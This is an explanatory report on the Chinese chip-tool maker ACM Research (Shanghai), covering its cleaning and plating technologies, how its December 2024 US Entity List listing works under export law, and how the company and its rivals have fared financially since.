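# ACM Research (Shanghai), the US Entity List and China's Drive for Domestic Chipmaking Equipment

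## What does ACM Shanghai make, and what has it to do with AI computing power?

ACM Research (Shanghai), Inc., or ACM Shanghai, builds machines for fabs, the factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Most of its machines clean the wafers. Others plate them with copper, heat them, coat them or prepare finished chips for packaging. Nearly all of its customers are in mainland China, but its majority owner is ACM Research, Inc., an American company incorporated in Delaware and listed on Nasdaq. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put ACM Shanghai on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send it goods under US export jurisdiction. The listing was part of a package of measures meant to hold back China's production of advanced chips, including those used to train and run AI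 models.

### From AI chips back to valves

A maker of washing equipment matters to AI because of compute governance, which means steering or limiting AI development by controlling the computing hardware it needs. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised processors at once. These are easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed across a border, because officials can count processors, trace them and stop them at a port, and very few companies know how to make them. The known weaknesses of this approach are that smugglers move chips, customers rent computing power in third countries, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. A country that loses access to foreign hardware may also learn to build its own.

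An AI accelerator, the kind of processor Nvidia sells, consists of a large logic chip with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked in layers and connected by vertical wiring. Nvidia designs its logic chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. In China, Huawei designs its own accelerators and relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) to make the chips. SMIC is the country's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. All these chipmakers depend on equipment suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and other firms supply the tools for etching, deposition, inspection and cleaning. The equipment makers in turn buy pumps, valves,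 sensors and robot arms from other companies.

A government can step in at any of these points. It can block the sale of accelerators or HBM, forbid foundries abroad to make chips for Chinese designers, or stop Chinese fabs from buying foreign machines. Putting ACM Shanghai on the Entity List restricts an earlier stage, the supply of parts to a Chinese toolmaker. ACM Research's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, says that some American suppliers can no longer sell to the Shanghai company. It also names the Korean firm Ninebell as the main supplier of the robotic assemblies that move wafers inside ACM's tools.

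Because valves are several steps removed from AI chips, a ban on them takes longer to reduce the supply of chips than a ban on accelerators, which takes effect with the next shipment. The toolmaker must first use up its stocks and fail to find another supplier, and the resulting shortage of tools must then delay a fab's building schedule. The ban can fail at each of these stages.

### Washing and plating

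Fabs build a chip in layers. They deposit a film, pattern it, etch away the unwanted parts, polish the surface flat and repeat, for hundreds of steps. Nearly every step leaves dirt behind. *半导体清洗设备* (胡 and 吴, 2020), a Chinese brokerage study of cleaning equipment, explains that contaminants left on the wafer make chips fail. It puts wet methods, which use liquid chemicals, at more than 90% of all cleaning.

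ACM Research's *Form 10-K* for 2024 describes several points at which a fab cleans wafers. After polishing, the fab has to remove residue from the abrasive slurry. After etching the tiny holes that will carry wiring between layers, it has to clear debris that could short the circuit. Before lining those holes with a barrier metal, it has to strip off oxidised copper, which the barrier sticks to poorly. Fabs also regularly clean test wafers for reuse, since 20 to 30% of the wafers circulating in a fab are used only to check the process.

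A force strong enough to dislodge a particle from a wafer may also break the structure underneath. ACM's main cleaning tools use megasonic energy, which is very high-frequency sound sent through a liquid. The sound forms bubbles, and their motion helps shake particles loose. If the sound source is fixed, some parts of the wafer receive more energy than others. ACM's Space Alternated Phase Shift (SAPS) technology moves or tilts the source while the wafer rotates underneath. This keeps changing the gap between them, so each point on the wafer receives about the same amount of energy, even if the wafer is warped.

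SAPS evens out the energy, but bubbles can still implode and fire hot, high-pressure jets at the surface. In its own tests, ACM Research found that any energy high enough to clean also damaged fragile features smaller than 70 nanometres. Timely Energized Bubble Oscillation (TEBO) changes the pressure in a rapid sequence so that the bubbles swell and shrink without collapsing. The company has shown damage-free cleaning on customers' wafers with features of 16 to 19 nanometres. It estimates that a fab could use TEBO in as many as 50 steps when making a DRAM chip and in 15 or more when making a logic chip with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors of advanced processors. ACM Research acknowledges that a TEBO clean can take up to five times as long as the alternatives.

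These are the vendor's own claims, and an outside view is less flattering. SemiAnalysis' *ACM Research, China’s Most Successful Semiconductor Capital Equipment Provider* reported that Samsung, Intel and TSMC used SAPS in none of their leading-edge FinFET processes, because fine patterns collapsed. It did find that SK Hynix and China's Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) used TEBO to make NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. The technology had therefore proved itself in serious memory fabs, whose requirements are well below those of the most demanding logic.

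A third cleaning product, Tahoe, is meant mainly to reduce spending on chemicals. Machines that wash one wafer at a time clean well, but most of the hot sulfuric acid spins off the wafer before reacting. Tahoe uses much less acid because it does the acid steps on a batch of wafers in a bath and washes wafers one at a time only for the final clean.

Copper plating is the other established business. A wafer with a very thin "seed" layer of copper goes into a bath of dissolved copper, and an electric current makes the metal grow into the trenches that will become the chip's wiring. Thin seed layers conduct poorly, so copper tends to build up faster near the edge, where the electrical contacts are. ACM's front-end plating tool uses several anodes so it can adjust the current zone by zone. The company also sells a version for filling through-silicon vias, vertical copper connections that pass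 through a chip. HBM depends on these connections, so this small product line is more directly connected to AI hardware than most of the wafer-cleaning machines are.

Since then ACM has moved into neighbouring steps. It sells vertical furnaces, which were its first dry tools. In 2022 it launched plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition (PECVD) tools, which use an electrically charged gas to lay down thin films, and "track" machines, which coat wafers with light-sensitive resist and develop it after exposure. It also offers equipment for panel-level packaging, in which chips sit on a large rectangular panel instead of a round wafer. ACM Research estimates that the world market for PECVD, track and furnace tools was worth $10.9 billion in 2025, compared with $8.8 billion for cleaning and plating. But customers are still evaluating much of ACM's newer equipment. In 2025 cleaning brought in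 69.5% of revenue, while plating, furnaces and other technologies brought in 22.1%. Advanced packaging, services and spare parts together made up the remaining 8.4%.

### Why fabs seldom change suppliers

Yield, the share of output that works, explains a lot about how fabs buy equipment. If each step in a 100-step process spoiled one chip in a thousand, about 90% of the chips would survive (0.999 to the power of 100). If each step spoiled five in a thousand, only about 61% would. Losses compound in real fabs too, but real steps are neither independent nor equally risky, so these figures are only an illustration.

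If the fab with the better process replaces just one cleaning tool with a cheaper model that gets 95% of chips through its step unharmed, overall yield drops from 90.5% to 86.0%. If the fab processes 50,000 wafers a month, and each would be worth $5,000 if every chip on it worked, that drop costs it about $11 million a month. ACM's machines sell for between $0.5 million and a little over $5 million, and one of its larger SAPS models, at up to 375 wafers an hour, could in principle handle that step for the whole fab. The loss in a single month would therefore be greater than any possible saving on the purchase price.

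A fab therefore tests a new machine at length before relying on it, a process called qualification. ACM ships a "first tool" to the customer's site for evaluation. Some customers pay nothing unless they accept it, and ACM Research warns investors that revenue from such a machine may take 24 months or longer. The sales cycle, from first contact to purchase order, generally takes 6 to 24 months. At the end of 2025, the company had $145.5 million worth of first tools at customers' plants awaiting acceptance. For repeat orders, it books revenue on shipment or delivery.

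Once a tool has qualified, the fab usually keeps buying it for that step and that generation of chips as long as it performs to specification. This protects the earliest suppliers, which in wafer cleaning were mostly Japanese. According to Gartner, Japan's SCREEN and Tokyo Electron held 45.1% and 25.3% of the world market in 2020, followed by SEMES of Korea with 14.8% and Lam Research of the United States with 12.5%. ACM Shanghai had about 3% worldwide but more than 20% in China, according to 蒋 (2021), *国内清洗设备龙头，加速布局平台化*, a broker's report written for its Shanghai share offering. (These worldwide shares total slightly more than 100%; such discrepancies are common in this industry's market-share figures.) In 2025 ACM Shanghai's cleaning sales were $626 million, nearly 9% of the global market as the company estimates it.

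ACM's main Chinese rival is NAURA, which makes a much wider range of equipment. *China semiconductor crisis breeds opportunity* (Ling, 2025), a report from the Singaporean bank DBS, describes NAURA as the only Chinese company among the world's top chip equipment makers and treats ACM as a specialist in cleaning and surface preparation. The number of competitors matters for the argument about AI chips. While ASML's best lithography machine has no alternative supplier, a fab that cannot buy from ACM can turn to several others, at least one of them Chinese, although it would have to go through qualification again.

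### An American parent with a Chinese business

ACM Research began in California in 1998 and has run its business mainly through ACM Shanghai since 2005. Its first important customer was the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, which began evaluating a SAPS machine in 2009, placed a first order in 2011 and ordered several more in 2013. The big Chinese fabs followed from 2015. ACM Shanghai listed its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, in November 2021. The parent's stake fell from 81.5% at the end of 2024 to 74.6% by the end of 2025, after ACM Shanghai sold new shares in a private offering.

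ACM Shanghai's parent, ACM Research, is a US company and so within the US government's reach, but the group's engineers, factory and know-how are mainly in Shanghai. At the end of 2025, ACM Research had 2,513 employees, of whom 29 worked in the United States and 127 in Korea, where a subsidiary of ACM Shanghai develops products and builds subsystems. The rest worked in mainland China and Taiwan. ACM Shanghai owns most of the group's patents and other intellectual property, which it developed in China. The parent tells its shareholders that money the subsidiary raises or earns is unlikely to be readily available to them.

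The older filings list the customers that accounted for at least a tenth of revenue. The 2020 figure below, from 蒋, covers ACM Shanghai alone; the later figures cover the whole group.

| Year | Largest customers and share of revenue | Together |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hua Hong, YMTC, SMIC, SK Hynix, JCET | 83.36% |
| 2022 | Hua Hong 18.2%, SMIC 15.6%, YMTC 10.0% | 43.8% |
| 2023 | SMIC 16.7%, SiEn 15.4%, CXMT 13.4% | 45.5% |
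| 2024 | Hua Hong 14.7%, SMIC 13.6%, YMTC 12.0%, PXW 11.9% | 52.2% |
| 2025 | Four unnamed customers: 17%, 14%, 12%, 10% | 52.2% |

A missing name means only that the customer fell below the threshold, so Hua Hong and YMTC may well have bought a lot in 2023.

Among ACM Research's customers, SMIC has the clearest link to AI. It makes Huawei's Ascend processors, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and Ling expects it to lead the replacement of foreign supply in advanced chips. But most of SMIC's chips are older and simpler. ACM Research does not publish which production lines its tools went to, so a SAPS machine sold to SMIC may be cleaning wafers for AI processors or for car parts.

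Hua Hong, the largest customer in both 2022 and 2024, is a foundry group that dominates older generations of chips in China, such as microcontrollers and power electronics. AI servers contain some of these chips, but a lack of them is not what holds back China's AI developers. YMTC makes NAND flash, which is used in the drives that store training data and finished models. Data centres need a lot of it, but it cannot replace HBM. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is the memory maker most relevant to AI, because it makes DRAM, the type of chip that is stacked to make HBM. It accounted for 13.4% of ACM's sales in 2023 and fell below the threshold the next year. Of the other two, SiEn makes power chips and PXW is a foundry in Shenzhen.

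ACM Research's annual report for 2025 no longer names its largest customers. US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much of its revenue came from each very large customer, but not who the customer is. The report still breaks revenue down by customer type. Foundries and other logic makers fell from 71% of revenue in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while memory makers rose from 22% to 27% and packaging and wafer-processing customers doubled from 7% to 14%. Outsiders can see that memory makers bought more, but can no longer tell whether the buyer was YMTC, which makes flash, or CXMT, which makes the DRAM that AI accelerators need.

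## What does it mean in law to put an equipment maker on the Entity List?

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which took effect on 2 December, added 140 entries, including ACM Shanghai, several of its Chinese subsidiaries and ACM Research Korea. Nine of the entries include the name of ACM Shanghai's rival NAURA.

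### The stated ground and ACM's reply

BIS gave the same reason for adding more than a hundred of the new entities, including ACM, which was that they aid the development or production of chips for military end use. It published no facts specific to ACM. It gave more specific reasons for some other companies, such as SiCarrier, a toolmaker in Shenzhen, which it listed because the company might help Huawei make advanced chips in China.

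ACM Research (2024) replied nine days later that nobody had notified ACM Shanghai or its subsidiary of any specific wrongdoing. The government can list a company that has broken no law. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to publish those facts.

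The policy behind the package explains the choice of ACM better than the one-line military ground does. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the press release of the same day, gives two objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry that doesn't need foreign suppliers. A successful toolmaker in Shanghai contributes to that industry's growth regardless of what its customers do with their chips.

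A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a name by majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep ACM Shanghai on the list. BIS does not have to consult the public before changing the list.

### Who may no longer supply what

For ACM's entries, BIS requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR and applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses an application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. "Subject to the EAR" covers everything located in the United States, US-made goods anywhere in the world, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad.

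Suppliers in any country are responsible for meeting the licence requirement. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside China. A distributor in Singapore with American valves in its warehouse needs a licence to sell them to ACM Shanghai, and so does a dealer in Shanghai. Software and unpublished technical drawings are covered too. ACM Research owns most of ACM Shanghai but needs the same licence as any other supplier to send it an American part. BIS also listed the Korean subsidiary, which builds subsystems for the group's tools, and this closed an obvious way around the requirement.

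Goods already in transit on 2 December could still be delivered if they arrived by 2 January 2025. BIS expected the whole rule to bring in only about 200 extra licence applications a year, little more than one for each newly listed entity. This suggests that BIS expected most suppliers to stop selling rather than apply for licences.

ACM Shanghai's listing restricts what goes into its factory but does not in itself stop Chinese fabs from buying its machines. The licence requirement applies when a listed company buys an item, receives it or is its end user. When a Chinese fab orders a cleaning machine, ACM Shanghai is the seller, so its listing adds no licence requirement to the sale. However, the EAR forbid anyone to buy or use an item knowing that it was supplied in breach of the rules, so a machine containing smuggled American parts is a legal risk for its buyer as well.

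ACM Research expected the damage to its supply chain to be manageable, because it had alternative suppliers, and sales outside China to be unaffected. It thought its Chinese sales would depend partly on how the wider package of US restrictions changed its customers' spending plans.

### One valve and two pumps

Suppose ACM Shanghai needs a valve made in Ohio for $400 and a chemical pump made in Japan for $10,000. The valve is American, so selling it to ACM Shanghai requires a licence, even if it is an ordinary part that any unlisted company in China could buy without one.

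The Japanese pump falls under US law only if some rule brings it there, usually the de minimis rule. That rule covers a foreign-made item when controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. Suppose a Japanese manufacturer puts $1,500 worth of controlled American parts into a $10,000 pump. The share is 15%, so under US law the company may ship the pump to ACM Shanghai without a licence. If a second manufacturer uses $3,000 worth in a pump of the same price, the share is 30%, the pump is subject to the EAR, and BIS will presumably refuse the licence.

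Only some American parts count as controlled. Under the EAR's guidelines for the calculation, the manufacturer classifies each American part and checks whether that part, shipped on its own, would need a licence for the country the pump is going to. Parts that need a licence only because the buyer is on the Entity List do not count. If $2,000 of the $3,000 of American parts in the second pump were everyday seals and screws that need no licence for China, the controlled share would be $1,000 out of $10,000, or 10%, and the manufacturer could ship the pump. American seals that may not be shipped to ACM Shanghai on their own may therefore be shipped there inside a Japanese pump. A manufacturer just above the threshold can also get below it by replacing a few American parts.

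### What the missing footnote leaves open

A foreign-made item with no American parts may still fall under the EAR if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment to produce it. Rules that extend the EAR in this way are called foreign direct product rules, and the December 2024 package contained two new ones for chipmaking equipment. The first applies when the supplier knows that equipment of specified types is going to China, whoever the buyer is. It exempts shipments from a list of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. The second applies to organisations whose Entity List entry is marked Footnote 5, and it covers a wider range of foreign-made equipment and related items. For equipment under either rule, BIS also cut the de minimis threshold for American chips to zero, so one US-made chip on a control board brings the whole machine under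 the EAR.

BIS put Footnote 5 on nine of the 140 new entries and on seven older ones. The nine are fabs and research institutions, and ACM is not among them. Foreign companies can therefore keep selling parts made with US technology to ACM Shanghai, as long as the controlled American content stays below the threshold and no other rule applies. The first pump can still be sold to ACM, and so may the robotic assemblies it buys from Ninebell in Korea, depending on what is in them. If ACM's entry had carried Footnote 5, a single American chip in either product could have been enough to block the sale, provided that product was among the specified items.

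The footnote can still affect ACM through its customers SMIC, PXW and SiEn, whose entries now carry it. US law treats a machine that ACM builds in Shanghai as foreign-made. If the machine is of a specified type and contains an American chip, delivering it to SMIC formally requires a US licence because of SMIC's entry, not ACM's. It is less clear how US officials would detect a sale between two companies in Shanghai, although they could question ACM's American parent.

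### Listing a fab, listing a toolmaker, controlling a type of machine

The companion rule issued the same day put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, including certain cleaning tools, and on three types of software. It also restricted both American and foreign-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI accelerators, but made an exception for some sales.

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
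|---|---|---|
| Listing a fab, such as SMIC | Machines, spare parts and materials under US jurisdiction for that fab; with Footnote 5, more foreign-made machines too | Supplies to unlisted fabs; most goods with no US connection |
| Listing an equipment maker, such as ACM Shanghai | Parts, software and technology for building its machines | Sales of its finished machines; foreign parts outside the EAR |
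| Controlling a type of equipment for all of China | That type of machine, for any Chinese buyer | Machines below the technical limits; machines that Chinese firms build without items under US jurisdiction |

Listing a fab works fastest, since the machines it already has need foreign spare parts. But a listing applies to named companies, so a group can build its next plant under a new company, and officials then have to find out who is behind it. Officials can also adjust the terms of each entry. Under BIS's revised terms, SMIC faces a presumption of denial, except for items for making chips on older 200-millimetre wafers, which officials consider case by case.

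A control on a type of machine doesn't have to name companies, but it needs a technical definition, and a fab can still buy a foreign machine that falls just outside it. Such a control also creates demand for substitutes, because a fab that can no longer get a Korean or American cleaning tool will turn to ACM or NAURA. Listing toolmakers is meant to make those substitutes harder to build.

BIS also took a smaller step, removing three Chinese companies from its Validated End-User programme, which lets approved firms receive certain goods without individual licences. The three included Shanghai Huahong Grace, part of ACM's customer Hua Hong, and the etching-tool maker AMEC, which had asked to leave.

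### Controls that would survive a delisting

Even if ACM Shanghai came off the Entity List, it could not buy components freely, because section 744.23 of the EAR separately controls components for Chinese equipment makers. A supplier needs a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive goods, if it knows that a company in China will use the item to develop or produce specified chipmaking equipment or parts for it. Goods outside the catalogue are exempt from this control. The 2024 listing therefore made less difference for a special corrosion-resistant valve in the catalogue than for an ordinary valve from Ohio.

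Section 744.6 restricts people rather than goods. US citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law may not, without a licence, support the production of advanced-node chips in China, even with equipment that is not subject to the EAR. The regulations define advanced-node chips as logic chips that are of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or that use FinFETs or newer transistor designs; NAND flash with at least 128 layers; and DRAM above a set density. An American engineer may therefore need a licence to service a wholly Chinese machine on SMIC's most advanced line. The section exempts individuals who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. That exemption does not obviously cover an American employed by ACM Shanghai, which has its own headquarters in China.

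### Ownership counts downwards

According to the law firm Fenwick, a BIS listing before 2025 did not extend to a listed company's subsidiaries. That is why the 2024 rule names so many subsidiaries individually. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any non-US entity that listed parties own by 50% or more. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of different listed parties are added together. If ACM Shanghai held 30% of a parts maker and NAURA held 25%, their combined 55% would bring the parts maker under the restrictions.

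The rule was in effect for about six weeks before Washington suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview before BIS did. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that China also extended the pause on several of its own measures by two months. For now, a supplier has to check only the names and addresses on the list, but one signing a long contract with an unlisted subsidiary has to consider whether the rule will return in January.

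Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would not cover ACM Research. The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, but ACM Research is the parent of ACM Shanghai and would be caught only if listed parties owned at least half of it. ACM Shanghai does not own the parent's other direct subsidiaries, so the rule would not reach them through it either. As a Delaware corporation, the parent also falls under the exception for US entities. Listing it would have little effect anyway, since a sale between American companies inside the United States is not an export. The parent can buy valves in Ohio without the licence, but needs it to send them to ACM Shanghai.

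### The measures of 2026 concern chips

The rules on AI chips apply ownership in the opposite direction, from the buyer up to its owner. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is in, say, Malaysia. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described this as closing a potential loophole. 闫 (2026) reported in *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* that China's commerce ministry protested.

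BIS dates the requirement to November 2023 and says exporters had begun to wonder about it after May 2025, when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader rule on AI chips. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) likewise called the guidance more a clarification than a new curb. The guidance does not mention chipmaking equipment.

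A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went further, again on the side of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for AI chips going to a data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The rule also tightens the checks that foundries make on chip designers, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. None of its main changes concerns parts for toolmakers. (It keeps an exemption called "License Exception ACM", which stands for Advanced Compute Manufacturing and has nothing to do with the company.)

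New listings have stalled. TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Reuters, said in June that the US government was holding back Entity List entries for more than a hundred Chinese companies. They include the DRAM maker CXMT, an ACM customer whose entry officials had prepared the year before.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a much larger step on equipment, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would push allied governments to adopt US restrictions on chipmaking machines. Its supporters, led by Senator Pete Ricketts, are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the year-end recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls, after which their companies would face penalties and limits on market access.

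ASML has the most to lose. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would end the Dutch company's sales and maintenance of chip machines in China, which could cost it as much as $9 billion in sales. 葉 cites a milder JPMorgan estimate, a 10% cut in ASML's expected 2028 revenue, and describes stricter licensing and limits on maintenance for its deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation behind its best. The two accounts differ on how close the bill comes to a complete ban, and Congress may still change the text.

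European governments object to the method more than to the aim. Five countries, including Germany and France, backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The White House has told the Europeans only that the initiative comes from Congress.

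The bill could help or hurt ACM Shanghai. Japan's Tokyo Electron, one of the two biggest makers of cleaning equipment, would come under the same pressure as ASML, and Chinese fabs that lost access to its machines would have one more reason to buy from ACM. But if the allies also had to match the American restrictions on parts for listed toolmakers, the Japanese pump with 15% American content would need a licence too, from the Japanese government.

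## How have ACM Shanghai and other Chinese toolmakers fared since the listing?

ACM has kept growing since December 2024, but it earns less on each machine. The figures below come from the American parent, ACM Research, which reports results for the whole group in dollars under US accounting rules. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what the company sells.

| Period | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Gross margin |
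|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $558 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $782 million | +40% | 50.1% |
| 2025 | $901 million | +15% | 44.4% |
| January–September 2026 | $892 million | +36% | about 44% |
| 2026, company forecast | $1.24–1.28 billion | +38% to +42% | – |

The forecast dates from November. Until then, the company had expected at most $1.175 billion, according to *ACM Research (NASDAQ:ACMR) Posts Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.05 EPS* (Bannon, 2026).

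### The weak year after the listing

Revenue overstates how well the group did in 2025. ACM Research (2026) reported that shipments, which include first tools that customers have yet to accept, fell 12.2% to $854 million. The group shipped about $190 million more than it booked as revenue in 2024, but $47 million less than it booked in 2025. Some of the 2025 revenue therefore probably came from machines shipped before the listing.

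According to VectorShift, a website that summarises earnings calls, management attributed the fall in shipments to unusually high shipments in 2024, customers postponing deliveries into early 2026, and a shortage of parts. Only the shortage could be a direct result of the listing, and the company did not say how much of the fall it caused. Shipments then grew by 36% in the second quarter of 2026 and 31% in the third. The postponed deliveries could explain this growth, but so could ACM finding new suppliers.

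The fall in gross margin cost more. At its 2024 margin, ACM Research would have made about $51 million more gross profit in 2025, which is more than the fall in its operating income, from $151 million to $109 million. The margin dropped to 40.9% in the last quarter, which the company blamed on its product mix, competition in a few less demanding cleaning tools, and inventory charges, without mentioning the Entity List. A listed toolmaker might well have to write down parts, since it has reason to stock up on components and may be left with useless ones after redesigning a machine around a new supplier, but companies also write down parts when they misjudge demand.

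There is no public figure for what the group pays to replace the American suppliers it has lost. In August 2026 its chief executive, David Wang, described "a little bit constraint for supply", according to Motley Fool's *ACM Research (ACMR) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some mechanical parts and robots were taking six months to arrive instead of four. Wang was talking about components for the whole industry, and worldwide shipments of chipmaking equipment were 23% higher that quarter than a year before, so toolmakers not on the Entity List were seeking many of the same parts.

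ACM's rivals are also having trouble with parts. NAURA told investors that shortages of certain materials were putting some deliveries at risk, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. NAURA's gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4% in the first nine months of 2026. The company attributed the fall to new products still in testing, discounts for large customers and the cost of changing components. The component changes may include replacements for American parts, but NAURA does not give their cost separately.

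### Plating overtakes cleaning as the source of growth

All of the group's growth in 2026 has come from products other than the cleaning machines it is known for. In the first half of the year, cleaning revenue fell from $285 million to $255 million, while revenue from plating, furnaces and related tools rose from $76 million to $213 million, according to ACM Research. In the third quarter, plating grew by 83% and packaging tools by 71%, which implies that cleaning revenue rose by about 16%. Cleaning revenue for the first nine months was about $466 million, the same as a year earlier.

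By mid-2026 the company had shipped 2,000 plating chambers, compared with 500 by 2022. This could matter for AI hardware, because HBM, the memory in AI accelerators, depends on copper plating, but the company does not say how many of these chambers work on HBM. ACM Research's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter attributes the higher demand partly to its Chinese customers' long-term plans to add capacity and win a larger share of the world chip market.

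### The subsidiary's accounts

ACM Shanghai publishes its own accounts, in yuan and under Chinese rules, and they show much slower growth than its parent reported. Revenue rose 11.6% to 5.74 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 金融界's *盛美上海第三季度归母净利润同比降85.70%，截至9月29日在手订单同比增88.20%* (2026). The parent, which sells largely the same machines, reported growth of 36%.

The most likely explanation is timing. The parent books revenue from repeat orders when it ships or delivers them, while the subsidiary seems to depend more on when customers finish installing and testing a machine. Shipment figures are less affected by these accounting rules, and ACM Shanghai's shipments rose by 34%, close to the growth in the parent's revenue. If so, much of the difference should appear in the subsidiary's later results. ACM Shanghai's 2026 forecast of 8.2 to 8.8 billion yuan already requires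 it to book at least 2.46 billion in the last quarter, up from 2.02 billion in the third.

Net profit in the third quarter fell by 85.7%, to 82 million yuan. The company attributed this to much smaller gains on its investments in other companies. Those smaller gains explain most of the fall, but profit excluding such one-off items also fell, by 29.9%. Research spending rose by 19% in the same quarter.

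On 29 September 2026, ACM Shanghai held unfilled orders worth 17.07 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion), 88.2% more than a year earlier and roughly twice its expected revenue for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Equipment Giant ACM Research Shanghai Backlog Surges 88%* (2026) links the increase to Chinese fabs replacing foreign tools and to demand for AI infrastructure. ACM's deliveries also rose by a third, so new orders, rather than a failure to deliver, must explain most of the increase. Management says that the company's two plants in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, can produce up to $3 billion worth of machines a year, so factory space is not the obstacle to filling these orders. Customers can still postpone deliveries, as they did in 2025.

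ACM Shanghai could still raise money from investors after the listing. Nine months later, it sold new shares privately at 116 yuan each and raised about $623 million, as ACM Research (2025) reported. ACM Research, its parent, sold some of its own holding in February 2026 at 160 yuan a share, reducing its stake to 73.6%. By the end of September the stock market valued ACM Shanghai at more than $20 billion. A 73.6% stake would be worth almost $15 billion at that valuation, but in November all of ACM Research was worth only about $3.1 billion, according to International Business Times' *ACM Research Stock Rebounds 13% After Steep Post-Earnings Drop* (2026). Part of the gap arose because the parent's shares fell sharply between those dates. Investors also seem to doubt that the parent's shareholders will ever receive much of ACM Shanghai's value.

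### A share of about 2%

The research firm Gartner estimates that spending on wafer fab equipment in China was $40.0 billion in 2024 and $39.3 billion in 2025. ACM Research's revenue equaled about 2.0% of that spending in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so the company seems to have gained share in a flat market.

Measured by the value of machines shipped, however, ACM's share of Chinese spending fell from 2.4% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025. Neither calculation gives a true market share, because ACM's revenue includes spare parts, services and some sales outside China, while Gartner's total includes lithography and other machines that ACM does not make. The total is also uncertain. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, puts Chinese spending in 2025 at $49.3 billion, using a broader definition that includes testing and packaging equipment. On that figure, ACM's share was 1.8%.

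### Listed and unlisted rivals

The package that put ACM Shanghai on the Entity List also added NAURA and Piotech, a maker of deposition tools, but not AMEC, which makes etching tools. All four companies publish accounts under Chinese rules.

| Company | Added in December 2024? | Revenue, January–September 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Change in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Shanghai | Yes | 5.74 billion yuan | +11.6% | +7.6% |
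| NAURA | Yes | 31.47 billion yuan | +15.3% | +1.3% |
| Piotech | Yes | – | – | +1.8% |
| AMEC | No | 10.33 billion yuan | +28.1% | +17.2% |

AMEC, which is not on the Entity List, grew fastest. 华尔街见闻's *中微公司：2026年第三季度净利润13.09亿元，同比增长159.02%* (2026) reports that its third-quarter net profit rose 159.02% from a year earlier. AMEC's gross margin also rose by 2.6 percentage points in the first half of the year, while NAURA's fell over the first nine months. This is what one would expect if the listing had made parts scarcer and more expensive.

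But the comparison rests on four companies that sell different machines to fabs at different stages of construction. The brokerage Everbright Securities attributes Piotech's slow third quarter to a strong quarter the year before and a change in which products customers accepted. AMEC also faces US controls, because the separate rule on components for Chinese toolmakers applies to it. The choice of accounts matters even more, because a company on the Entity List would top the table if it used the 36% growth that ACM Research reported for largely the same business.

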